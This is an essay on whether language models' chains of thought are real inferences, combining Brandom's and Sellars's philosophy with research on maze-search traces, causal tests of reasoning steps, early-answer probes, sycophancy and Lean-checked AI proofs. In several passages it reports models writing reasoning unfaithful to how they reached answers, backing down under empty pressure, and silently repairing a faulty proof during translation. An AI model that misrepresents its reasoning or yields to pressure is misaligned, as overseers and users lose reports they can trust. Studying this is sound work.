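Valmeekam and colleagues trained networks with about 380 million weights from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes. Some saw only the mazes and the correct paths. Others also saw the search record for each maze before the path. For a third group, the researchers shuffled the records, so each maze came with its own correct path but a different maze's search record. The table shows the percentage of new mazes for which each network found a working path.

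| Training mazes | Steps before the path | Same type of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Caves dug by a random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Without loops | Record of this maze | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Without loops | Record of another maze | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |
| With loops | Record of this maze | 56.2 | 19.9 | 62.1 |
| With loops | Record of another maze | 89.1 | 29.0 | 95.4 |

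Networks trained on the wrong records did about as well as those trained on the right ones, and sometimes far better. But the records they wrote for new mazes were never valid, so their paths can't have followed from correct search steps, and the records fail as arguments for those paths.

The networks trained on correct records also wrote some invalid ones before correct paths. For the first of these networks, 97.7% of the records before correct paths were valid on familiar mazes, but the figure was only 51.8% for a network trained on fewer mazes and tested on the hardest problems. The invalid records are weaker evidence than they seem, because the checking program rejects a record of thousands of tokens for a single mistake, and a student can make a mistake in one line of a calculation and still use the rest. The most informative error is when the record leads to one path and the network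 writes another. The program detects this error too, but the overall percentages combine it with the smaller mistakes.

The comparison also doesn't prove that networks trained on correct records ignore the records' content. When the researchers shuffled only some of the records in a smaller training set, a small proportion of wrong records made the network worse, and performance recovered as the proportion grew. Valmeekam and colleagues think the records' consistency matters, not their correctness, but it is hard to see why a few wrong records would do any harm if the network never used their content. Perhaps a network learns to use records that are mostly right and to ignore records that are always wrong. The table also doesn't show whether shuffled records help because the network writes them before it answers or because learning to predict them teaches it something about mazes in general.

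Further training that rewarded correct paths weakened the connection between valid records and correct paths. For the network trained on correct records of mazes with loops, the success rate on such mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths that followed a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Developers of reasoning models also reward correct answers, so we can't assume that this training makes the written steps a better guide to how a model reached its answer.

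### When the steps do the work

Millière and Buckner cite formal work showing that a chain of thought lets a model solve inherently serial problems that it can't solve in a single forward pass. For example, suppose someone reads out a long list of swaps among five numbered cups and asks for their final order. The order after each swap depends on the order before it, but a forward pass has a fixed number of layers, however long the list is. With a chain of thought, the model can work out one swap, write down the new order, and start the next from there.

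So the answer isn't always fixed before the chain starts. But the network may not use the steps the way we read them. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes that we think of the tokens as storing the state of a computation between forward passes, regardless of their meaning in English. A network could in principle store the order of the cups in its choice between "thus" and "therefore". That stored order would then produce the answer, but a reader of the chain wouldn't recognise it.

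We can test whether a model uses the meaning a reader sees in a step by changing the step and predicting the exact answer that should result. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) does this with facts about made-up names. For example, a prompt might say that the teacher of Blick is Dornum, the owner of Dornum is Vasp and the owner of Grell is Tomp, then ask for the owner of the teacher of Blick. The model writes "Dornum" as its first step, then "Vasp", and answers "Vasp".

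The simplest test is to replace "Dornum" with "Grell" in the written step and let the model continue. If it uses the step, it should now answer "Tomp". Qwen3-4B, a small model, gave the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases. But it might do this only because it detects the altered text. In a stricter test, the researchers leave "Dornum" in the text but replace the activations there with those from a run in which the model wrote "Grell". The model then gave the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they put the same activations somewhere else.

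The answer wouldn't change in this way if it were already fixed or if the steps were just extra computation. So the steps the model wrote did much to produce the answer, as a reader would suppose. The stricter test may miss some cases, because the predicted answer appeared only 83% of the time when the researchers changed the activations for the original fact in the prompt. Results were weaker for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, whose rate was 54.8% overall and fell from 68.4% on two-step problems to 29.7% on six-step problems.

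In McCain's terms, the intervention shows that the answer depends on the first step, but he would say that only a direct cause of the answer can be its basis. If a person infers from the rain that the streets are wet, and from the wet streets that the trams are late, then on his view she bases her belief about the trams on the wet streets, not on the rain. McCain accepts that her belief still depends on the rain, and dependence, though the weaker relation, seems to be what we want to know about in a chain of thought.

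In the lookup problems, each step occurs once and the next step needs it, but ordinary chains repeat themselves. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single step in a reasoning chain hardly ever had a meaningful effect, apparently because the model could recover the answer from the other steps. The changed step may still have helped produce the original answer, just as the cat helped move the toilet roll even though the slope could have been enough.

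### Knowing the answer too soon

We would most expect a model to write a chain for an answer it already has when the question is easy. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained probes to read the final answer from the activations while the model was still writing the chain, and they also forced the models to answer early. On easy MMLU questions that mainly test recall, the probes could identify the final answer long before a reader of the chain could. Stopping a model once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% with similar accuracy. On the harder, multi-step GPQA questions, it cut token use by only up to 30%.

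Most of the text on the easy questions therefore had little to do with reaching the answer. The first part of the chain may still have mattered, since an answer settled early in the chain wasn't necessarily settled before the chain began. Changes of direction and sudden insights appeared almost only in responses where the probes showed a large shift towards a different answer, so the models weren't just imitating hesitation.

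A model's stated reasoning can also fit a fixed answer when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found models that gave the same answer to logically contradictory questions and supported it with different reasoning each time. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped. Each argument might be convincing on its own, but together they suggest that an inclination to say yes produced both answers and that the facts about the rivers came afterwards.

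### People's reasons

Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, lists among accounts of basing a proposal, which Boghossian rejected, that people's reasons are the ones they would give if asked. On this proposal, the argument about the ball standing still would be the basis of the model's answer simply because the model would repeat it. The experiment shows why that is hard to accept, and it is hard to accept for people too. If Trent's classmates asked why he thinks he should put up his hand, he might say that questions help everyone to learn. He might mean it and still change his mind as soon as the professor stops counting participation.

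Trent already has his belief when he explains it, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and may help produce it. A better comparison is someone working out a sum on paper. She works out each line partly from the ones before it, so the lines aren't a report of a calculation she did elsewhere. Millière and Buckner point out that a reasoning model doesn't necessarily use its steps this way, and the mazes and the lookup problems show that whether it does depends on the model and the task.

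A model's reasons are in one respect easier to discover than a person's, because we can give the model the same question with and without the professor, and it won't remember the first attempt. But the causes we find this way may not be *reasons*. Moore argues that a belief can't be based on a brain process, because basing is a relation between mental states. On that view, the activations for "Grell" can't be the model's reason for answering "Tomp" unless they amount to something like a thought about Grell.

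The professor's opinion might influence the model through an inference such as "An expert believes that the answer is A, so it is probably A." A student who wasn't sure about the ball could reasonably think this way. A model that did so would have drawn a sensible conclusion from good, though misleading, evidence. But its chain of thought would give a different and much worse argument, that the ball has zero acceleration because it is standing still. We would then misjudge the model's reasoning if we assessed only what it wrote.

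## A claim under challenge: inference as giving and defending reasons

A lawyer who trusts his cards must still defend the argument he presents in court, whatever convinced him of it. If the prosecutor finds a flaw, the lawyer must repair the argument or give it up. Some philosophers think this answerability is what makes an utterance a claim, and that inferring is a move in the practice of giving and asking for reasons. The idea comes from Wilfrid Sellars. McDowell, in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, quotes Sellars's remark that to call a state knowledge is to place it in a space of "justifying and being able to justify what one says".

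### What the parrot can't do

Robert Brandom, in *The Centrality of Sellars’ Two-Ply Account of Observation*, imagines a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as a person. But even a piece of iron is reliable in this sense, since it responds to differences in its surroundings by rusting in some of them.

A person who says "That's red" knows that the thing must be coloured, that its being scarlet would be a reason to call it red, and that it can't be red if it is green. The parrot knows none of this, and its squawk means nothing to it, though we can draw conclusions from the squawk as we can from a gauge.

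A person who sees that something is red can report it without inferring it. Brandom argues that even her report counts as a claim only because it can serve as a premise or a conclusion. So no language could consist of such reports alone.

Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* says that Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021 because they thought the models manipulate words without grasping meaning. But a model trained only on text has the opposite problem from Brandom's parrot. It can continue from "red" to "coloured" and "not green", but it has never responded to a red thing. Brandom calls moves from words to words empty if no moves from the world to words accompany them, and he says empty moves don't belong to a language game at all. It is less clear what he should say about a model that also takes photographs as input, or about one that learned its words from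 people who could see.

### Commitment, entitlement and the score

According to Brandom's *Articulating Reasons*, to say something is to undertake a commitment. The speaker authorises others to use her claim as a premise, and she takes responsibility for showing, if asked, that she is entitled to it, usually by giving other claims that support it. Someone who announces a storm based only on a guess is committed to the claim without being entitled to it.

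One claim can commit a speaker to another, or only entitle the speaker to it. *Inferences and Modal Vocabulary* (2020) illustrates both relations with Brandom's examples. Anyone committed to a figure's being rectangular is also committed to its being polygonal. A sailor who sees a red sky in the morning is entitled to say that a storm is probable, but a rising barometer may cancel that entitlement. Brandom explains in *Action Norms and Practical Reasoning* that two claims are incompatible when commitment to one precludes entitlement to the other. He calls the practice scorekeeping because each participant keeps track of what everyone is committed and entitled to, and a speech act matters for how it changes this score.

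Scores can differ because what follows from a claim depends on what else one accepts. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, cites an example from Brandom. "It's red" suggests that a raspberry is ripe, but a red blackberry is unripe. If Tom mistakes a blackberry for a raspberry and calls it red, he takes himself to have implied that it is ripe. His friend, who knows it is a blackberry, can hold that Tom's claim implies that it is unripe.

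This account separates the depressed man from the superstitious one without looking for a hidden state. If a friend asks why his having fun should mean that others suffer, the superstitious man owes an answer, while the depressed man can say he never meant one to follow from the other. The account also doesn't require a reasoner to approve each step by consulting a rule, the requirement that kept the Tortoise's list growing. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, explains that Brandom also refuses to reduce rule-following to regular behaviour, because people can regularly do the wrong thing. The rules exist in how participants treat one another's moves.

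### A red sky and a rising barometer

Suppose a sailor tells a model that the sky was red at dawn and asks what weather to expect. The table shows the score he could keep for the model. The last three rows are alternative endings.

| Move | What the model is committed to | What it is entitled to |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes that a storm is probable today | The forecast and whatever follows from it | The forecast, as long as nobody questions it |
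| Asked why, it mentions the red sky | Also that the sky was red and that this is a reason to expect a storm | The red sky, on the sailor's word, and therefore the forecast |
| The sailor says that the barometer has risen since dawn | The same as before | The red sky, but no longer the forecast |
| Withdrawal: it accepts the reading and drops the forecast | The red sky and the rising barometer | Both |
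| Repair: it accepts the reading and says only that a storm is possible | The red sky, the barometer and the weaker forecast | All three |
| Apology only: it says the sailor is right, then tells him to stay in harbour because of the storm | The red sky, the barometer and the original forecast | The first two |

The withdrawal and the mere apology may begin with the same words. The sailor can tell them apart only by asking about something that depends on the forecast, such as whether to leave harbour.

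Brandom separates a speaker's entitlement to a claim from the claim's truth. On his account, the model was right to withdraw its claim that a storm was coming when the barometer rose, even if a storm then arrives.

Now suppose the sailor remembers that he took the first reading at his house and the second on the quay, forty metres lower. The descent alone would raise the reading by nearly 5 hectopascals, which may be the whole change. The red sky then supports the forecast again, and the model should be able to reinstate it. Schaefer (2016) argues that Brandom's theory has trouble with this step and needs to change so that speakers can recover a lost entitlement.

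### Good, bad and empty objections

We can test a model's commitment by varying the objection. For the forecast, the barometer reading is a good objection, "But today is Tuesday" is a bad one, and "Are you sure?" contains no reason.

If the model drops its forecast after "Are you sure?", the red sky did little to make the model keep it, even though the model had offered the red sky as its reason. The sailor also couldn't have relied on the forecast, because a claim withdrawn at the first question gives nobody much authority to build on it. If the model instead withdraws the forecast after hearing about the barometer, it has responded to something that affects its entitlement to the claim. As with the glass roof over the wet streets, that is some evidence of commitment.

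We need to know how often a model withdraws a forecast after a good objection and how often after an empty one, because neither rate means much alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model withdraws 70 of 100 forecasts after a good objection and 65 after an empty one, while another withdraws 70 and 5. The two models respond equally often to good objections, but the first withdraws almost as often when the objection is empty. We also need a control in which the user just asks for the forecast again, since some forecasts may change by chance.

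In Leighton's example, a model has named Sydney as the capital of Australia. A user says that it is Canberra, and the model apologises and agrees. Leighton explains that people who rate answers during post-training prefer such replies, so the model learns to produce them. We can't tell from this exchange whether the model responded to the fact or to being contradicted. To find out, we would have to let the model answer "Canberra" and have the user insist on Sydney. If the model apologises just as readily, its agreement in the first exchange was no evidence of commitment to the correct answer.

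"Are you sure?" can carry some information about whether an answer is right. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and users ask this after 30% of its wrong answers but only 10% of its right ones. When users ask, its answer is right in 0.08/(0.08 + 0.06), or about 57%, of cases. The model should become less confident but keep its answer. It should abandon the answer only if users ask more than four times as often after wrong answers as after right ones. An experimenter who asks after *every* answer conveys nothing about which are wrong, though the model cannot detect this. A model can therefore become slightly less confident and still be committed to its answer, but a complete reversal is usually incompatible with that commitment.

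Young's hints applied a related kind of pressure, but before the model answered. The professor's opinion, given without reasons, influenced about three times as many answers as the hint about the model's own earlier answer. This might mean models don't treat their earlier answers as binding. But the difference could also be reasonable, since an expert's word is better evidence than one's own earlier guess.

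### Claude on artificial companions

Muhammad tried a version of this test in November 2025 by asking Anthropic's Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude wrote that adults should generally be free to choose their relationships, and that AI companions can comfort lonely people but also carry risks such as dependency. It concluded that regulation would be better than a ban.

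Claude was first challenged to reconsider the question in terms of "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". It accepted that these were serious problems but kept its conclusion, adding that we regulate social media and dating apps instead of banning them. Muhammad objects that the harsher claims should have counted more against the argument. For instance, if companies exploit lonely people, an appeal to those people's free choice is weaker.

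But the prompt introduced new words without new evidence, so by the test above, Claude was right not to change its conclusion. Its mistake was to accept stronger claims about harm just because the user had supplied the vocabulary for them.

For the second challenge, Muhammad stipulated that long-term studies show companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. Claude replied that these findings would create "significant tension" with what it had said, and that prohibition "becomes more defensible" if the harm is severe. It never said its claim about comfort was false. Muhammad concludes that the model describes how a reasoner should revise its view but does not revise its own.

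This seems too harsh, since Claude couldn't check studies that its user had stipulated. Brandom retells a story by Sellars about John, who works in a tie shop and learns that under electric light he mistakes blue ties for green ones. John starts saying "It looks green", which expresses his inclination to call the tie green without claiming that it is. Claude withholds a claim in much the same way when it says "if", and with similar justification. But John can't be wrong about the tie while he withholds the claim, and a model that always hedged would make no claims we could hold it to.

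A better test would present real studies and ask later in the conversation whether a lonely friend should try a companion app. If Claude had given up its claim about comfort, its advice should change. Muhammad examined only one conversation, so we can't tell from it how often a model behaves this way. The conversation is also hard to score, because people who accept the same evidence can reasonably disagree about a ban.

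### Human ratings as sanctions

Arai and Tsugawa (2024) give the most favourable reading of language models in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* They argue that Brandom's theory suits models because it explains meaning by the inferences speakers make and the norms they follow, rather than by a relation between words and things. They expect that if we replaced every "Apples are red" in the training data with "Apples are rainbow-coloured", a model would come to believe the new claim. In their view, only people connect a text-only model with the world, so what is true for the model depends on agreement with people.

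They compare human ratings in post-training to the sanctions by which a community enforces its norms. Raters compare two replies to a prompt x, and a second network r learns to score replies by minimising

−ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

Here y_w is the reply that the raters preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)). The penalty is about 0.31 if the preferred reply scores one point higher than the other, and about 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce replies with high scores.

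A rater may prefer a reply because it is true or because it is polite. If raters like replies that politely back down after "Are you sure?", training rewards backing down even when the original answer was correct. A theory on which the ratings determine what is correct would imply that backing down is correct even then. Arai and Tsugawa recognize that Brandom distinguishes what people do from what is correct. They suggest that members of a practice can see a norm where an outsider sees only dispositions. That may be true of the raters, but a preference alone doesn't identify which claim was wrong, as a father does when he tells his child, "That's orange, not red."

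Arai and Tsugawa grant that it remains open whether models use concepts as rational beings do. They also see a mismatch between Brandom's theory, which starts from whole propositions, and networks that compute with continuous numbers.

The peer-reviewed paper *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) defends a similar-sounding but different claim, that language models have "inferential semantics". Its evidence is that they do well at recognising entailments and synonyms and are too small to have memorised all their training text. Recognising that buying a car implies buying a vehicle requires knowing that cars are vehicles, and Søgaard thinks that models have learned a broad network of such relations. But on this definition WordNet, a database of relations between words, could qualify too, even though it can't defend a claim. Søgaard's evidence therefore bears on whether models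 can recognise what follows from what, which the parrot can't, but doesn't address commitment.

### Participants without responsibility

Leighton accepts that models take part in inferential practice, because people can build on their outputs, challenge them and get corrections. Leighton calls models "norm-sensitive" because they adjust to norms through learned patterns, but denies that they are "norm-responsible". A responsible speaker recognises her claims as her own and accepts that they bind her. A model may change its answer to Canberra when corrected about Australia's capital, then repeat the original mistake in a new conversation.

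The restart doesn't settle whether a model can commit to a claim. A woman who forgets every conversation overnight might make the same mistake tomorrow, but she can still withdraw her claim today because of a good objection, so her commitment would be real, though short-lived. Leighton anticipates the reply that we could give a model a memory, and answers that retrieving an earlier statement isn't the same as owning it. To own its claims, a model would have to treat them as constraints on what it says later and reconcile any conflicts between them. Brandom similarly holds that someone who makes a judgement has to draw its consequences, find reasons for it and reject incompatible commitments.

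We could test part of this by showing a model two contradictory answers, sometimes labelled as its own and sometimes as another system's. If the model takes responsibility for its claims, it should explain or withdraw one of the answers when they are labelled as its own, but it need not do so when they are labelled as another system's. Leighton could say that a model that passed had only learned how people behave when shown their contradictions. The missing element would then have to be self-awareness, which Leighton also requires and which no pattern of defending and withdrawing claims could demonstrate.

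The test also raises the question of who the speaker is. The same weights can serve thousands of conversations at once and may produce "Canberra" in one and "Sydney" in another. The answers contradict each other if the model is the single speaker, but they are only a disagreement between two speakers if each conversation has its own.

Others deny that models make claims at all. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, by Hattiangadi and Schoubye, argues that the outputs have no meaning without a speaker's intentions, and that relations between concepts can't give them meaning. If so, there is no claim to challenge, though the paper accepts that people can learn truths from the text. Sambrotta thinks that models only simulate assertion, because the norms they learn concern which words occur together rather than which claims support others. This relies too heavily on how training works, since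 the network that followed chains of letters also learned by prediction, and it acquired a procedure that worked for combinations it had never seen.

### Ability or treatment?

On Brandom's account, a speaker's commitments depend partly on other people, who attribute them and hold the speaker to them. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) concludes that models only generate candidate moves and that people determine what standing those moves have. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) points to a problem with this arrangement. When a model states something more firmly than its evidence allows, readers may use the claim as a premise, and nobody holds the model accountable for what those readers conclude.

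Being treated as making claims can't be enough on its own. A ship's crew could agree to treat the parrot's squawks as claims and demand reasons for them, but the parrot still couldn't say what follows from "red". The ability to defend claims may not be enough either, because if nobody ever relied on a system's claims or questioned them, it would be hard to say what the system had authorised anyone to do.

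Parents ask a child "How do you know?" before she can give a good answer, and she gradually learns to give one. This suggests that treating her as someone who can give reasons helps create that ability, but only because she can respond to being treated that way. Unlike the parrot, a model can also respond, at least within a conversation.

Being answerable for a conclusion also differs from having drawn it. If an airline's chatbot works out from the fare rules that a passenger is due a refund, the passenger will hold the airline to that, and Leighton would agree that the people involved are responsible. But nobody at the airline considered the passenger's case. The airline also has to pay when a clerk works out the refund. We still don't conclude that the clerk made no inference, because her colleagues can ask how she got the result, and she can show them the rule or admit that she misread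 it.

Legal liability is therefore too strict a test of whether a system infers. The clerk's kind of answerability, which depends on what a system can do when someone asks, is closer to what Brandom needs. He doesn't seem to require feelings for it. In a lecture on artificial intelligence, he says that functionalism, which explains mental states by the role they play in a larger system, is more promising for beliefs than for pains. A machine without sensations could then still have beliefs if its states played the right role. But Block's conversation machine could also answer a colleague's questions about the refund, so even this kind of answerability doesn't distinguish working out a defence from looking it up.

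## A checked proof and a scored forecast: measuring how good an inference is

We can judge the chatbot's claim about the refund without knowing whether it worked the claim out or looked it up. Suppose the fare rules promise a refund to every passenger who arrives more than three hours late, and this passenger arrived four hours late. "The airline owes her a refund" is a good conclusion from these premises, whether a person or a chatbot draws it.

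The inference is good partly because its premises support the conclusion. Here they guarantee it, though a forecast can be good with weaker support. The conclusion also answers her question and does more than restate the premises. "She arrived four hours late, so she arrived four hours late" has the form "p, therefore p". It is valid, since the conclusion can't be false if the premise is true, but it is no use to her.

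A true conclusion isn't enough to make an inference good either. A clerk who decides claims by tossing a coin will sometimes grant a refund that the airline owes. His conclusion is then true, but only by luck, and he may refuse the next passenger with the same delay. A well-supported forecast can also turn out false.

Confidence in a conclusion should match the support for it. If the clerk is 90% sure of each of his two premises, a valid argument guarantees only that the conclusion is at least 80% probable, because in the worst case the chances of error add up. With a hundred premises, each 99% certain, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero.

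An argument can also lack a premise it needs. If the rules make an exception for storms, the clerk has to know what delayed the flight. Leaving a premise unstated is a fault when the reader can't supply it or when it may well be false. In other cases it can be fine, as in Sellars's step from rain to wet streets.

### Crossing out the sixes

A pupil simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and gets 1/4, which is correct. An examiner who looks only at the answer gives her full marks, but one who reads the working gives her none, because the same method turns 12/24 into 1/4 when it should be 1/2.

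Tests of language models in mathematics long relied on final answers, since a program can easily compare two numbers. In 2025, *Proof or Bluff?*, by Ivo Petrov and colleagues, showed that such tests can miss serious weaknesses in writing proofs. The researchers gave several leading models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which ask for full proofs, within hours of their release. Expert judges marked every solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 25% of the points and all the other models less than 5%, although such models were doing well in competitions that ask only for a number.

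A model can get the number without a proof by trying small cases and trusting the pattern. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, so a model that checked the first twenty cases might confidently say that it always gives a prime. But for n = 40 the result is 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A question about n = 30 wouldn't reveal the mistake, but a grader who asked for the proof would see that there wasn't one.

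The scores soon went out of date. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, OpenAI reported in July 2025 that an experimental model had earned 35 of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Three former medallists had marked its written proofs. By February 2026, OpenAI was trying an internal model on ten research problems. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) concedes that it is hard to establish whether answers to those problems are correct without expert review.

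Expert review also has limits. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* describes the proof of the Kepler conjecture, the claim that no way of stacking spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced the proof in 1998. After four years, a panel of twelve referees said it was 99% sure that the proof was correct. Hales wanted more certainty, so he started a project to check it by computer, which took until 2014.

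### Three lines of Lean

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Mathematicians now mostly discuss one called Lean. Here is the earlier argument about the trams in Lean:

```
theorem trams (Rain Wet Late : Prop)
    (h1 : Rain → Wet) (h2 : Wet → Late) (r : Rain) : Late :=
  h2 (h1 r)
```

The first line introduces three statements without specifying which are true. The second line names the premises: h1 is the premise that if it rained, the streets are wet; h2 is the premise that if the streets are wet, the trams run late; and r is the premise that it rained. The conclusion, that the trams run late, comes after the last colon.

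The third line is the proof. Lean treats a proof of "Rain → Wet" as a function that turns any proof of Rain into a proof of Wet. It checks the line from the inner brackets outwards. The function h1 takes a proof of Rain, and r is one, so "h1 r" is a proof of Wet. Applying h2 to that gives a proof of Late, which is the conclusion stated in the second line. Lean would reject "h2 r", because r is a proof of Rain and h2 takes a proof of Wet. The Tortoise's regress doesn't arise, because applying h1 to r is an operation the program performs, not another premise.

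No needed premise can go missing unnoticed. If we delete h2 from the second line, the third line fails. But Lean doesn't check whether it rained, and it doesn't know what the names mean. If we replace "Wet" with "Dry" throughout, the proof still passes. So does this one:

```
theorem same (p : Prop) (h : p) : p := h
```

Lean accepts "p, therefore p" as a valid deduction. For deductions, it settles whether the stated premises support the conclusion and whether any are missing, but people have to judge whether the conclusion was worth proving and whether the formal statement means what they think it does. The Lean reference manual contains the same caveat, and adds that users must trust whoever wrote the libraries that a proof imports.

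### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had not released. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes 372 families of related results from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors.

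OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Retraction Watch also reports that OpenAI revised 14 more to repair proofs, correct statements and clarify assumptions. A single wrong sign can invalidate a proof because every step has to be right. If each of 1,000 steps independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 37%.

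The three withdrawals out of 722 reflect only what people had found within a day, so they don't give an error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable. But Infobae reports that he expects some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries about the more than half that lack a Lean check. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. If each family answers one problem, the published results cover about 9% of the problems posed. We would need to see what the model wrote for the other 91% to find out how often it presents a wrong proof as a right one.

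Novelty needs a separate check, because Lean accepts a proof that uses borrowed ideas as readily as one that uses new ones. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had presented ten results on long-standing open problems. Experts who read the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it. The borrowing doesn't make the proofs less valid, but it means they add less to what mathematicians already knew.

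### The wrong proof that came out right

A Lean proof and the written proof next to it may also be different arguments. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) begin with the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, which is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They give a deliberately faulty proof, in which they factorise the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claim that both factors are non-negative. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. The claim about the factors is also wrong, since x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1.

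When asked to write this argument as a proof that Lean would accept, ChatGPT returned a correct proof with the right factors. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might conclude that the original argument was sound.

Something similar happened in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time, and published a paper with Lean code. One lemma in the paper gives a function a bound that requires four more derivatives of the input than of the output. Bastounis and colleagues found that the closest theorem in the Lean code needs five and proves its bound with a different infinite series. Elsewhere, the bounds differ in ways that make them hard to compare. When asked to look for discrepancies in the lemma, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the extra derivative in under four minutes.

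A difference of one derivative may not matter to the final theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But Lean does not guarantee that the paper's four-derivative lemma is true, which matters to a mathematician who uses it elsewhere.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical texts faithfully is, in general, harder than predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve. Their claim applies to a method that would have to resolve the ambiguities in every possible text. People can still compare one paper with its code, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

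A checked proof shows that the argument in the Lean file is valid. It doesn't show that the explanation printed beside it is correct, or how the model found either one. If Lehrer's lawyer had found a theorem in his cards and then written a proof of it in Lean, Lean would still have accepted the proof.

### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. These points determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, which is too long for anyone to referee by reading.

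Eight days earlier, as Xataka reports, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean. The answers for this proof show what such a check involves.

- *Is the formal statement the right one?* It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. It says that if zeta of s is zero, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Had Alpöge written his own version and included a condition that no number satisfies, a valid proof of it would have been worthless.
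- *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people ran it and got the same file, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).
- *Does it prove exactly that statement?* Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found that they match.
- *Does it exploit a fault in Lean?* Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Several checkers that different people had written independently also accepted the proof. One took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads.

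Everything in Lean depends on its kernel, the small part of the program that checks proofs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in the number of kernel bugs people found that year, after AI models had become good at finding them. Some people worried that a model might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, but Breitner has seen no model do so unless explicitly asked to. He wrote a new checker with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false theorem. This checker was among those that accepted Alpöge's code.

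By early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for the Riemann Hypothesis. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who was excited but said that no human yet fully understands the proof. Alpöge has not published a readable version. He admits in a footnote, cited in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, that his account of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense".

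The mathematicians who now believe the Riemann hypothesis are in much the same position as Hlobil's reader, who believes on an expert's word that the axioms of arithmetic support Fermat's Last Theorem. They infer the hypothesis from the premise that several good programs accepted a proof, not from the axioms. This inductive inference is very strong, but it gives them no new method for other problems, which is much of what they hope to get from a proof.

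Fermat's Last Theorem now has a machine-written Lean proof too. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines in eleven days. They proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them. The other 800 are presumably also valid, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them. Buzzard, who has led a human effort to formalise the theorem since 2024, compiled the code himself and said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

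Outsiders can't judge some claims. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory at the foundation of particle physics makes mathematical sense. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof until a committee of five physicists is convinced it is correct.

### If the card isn't red

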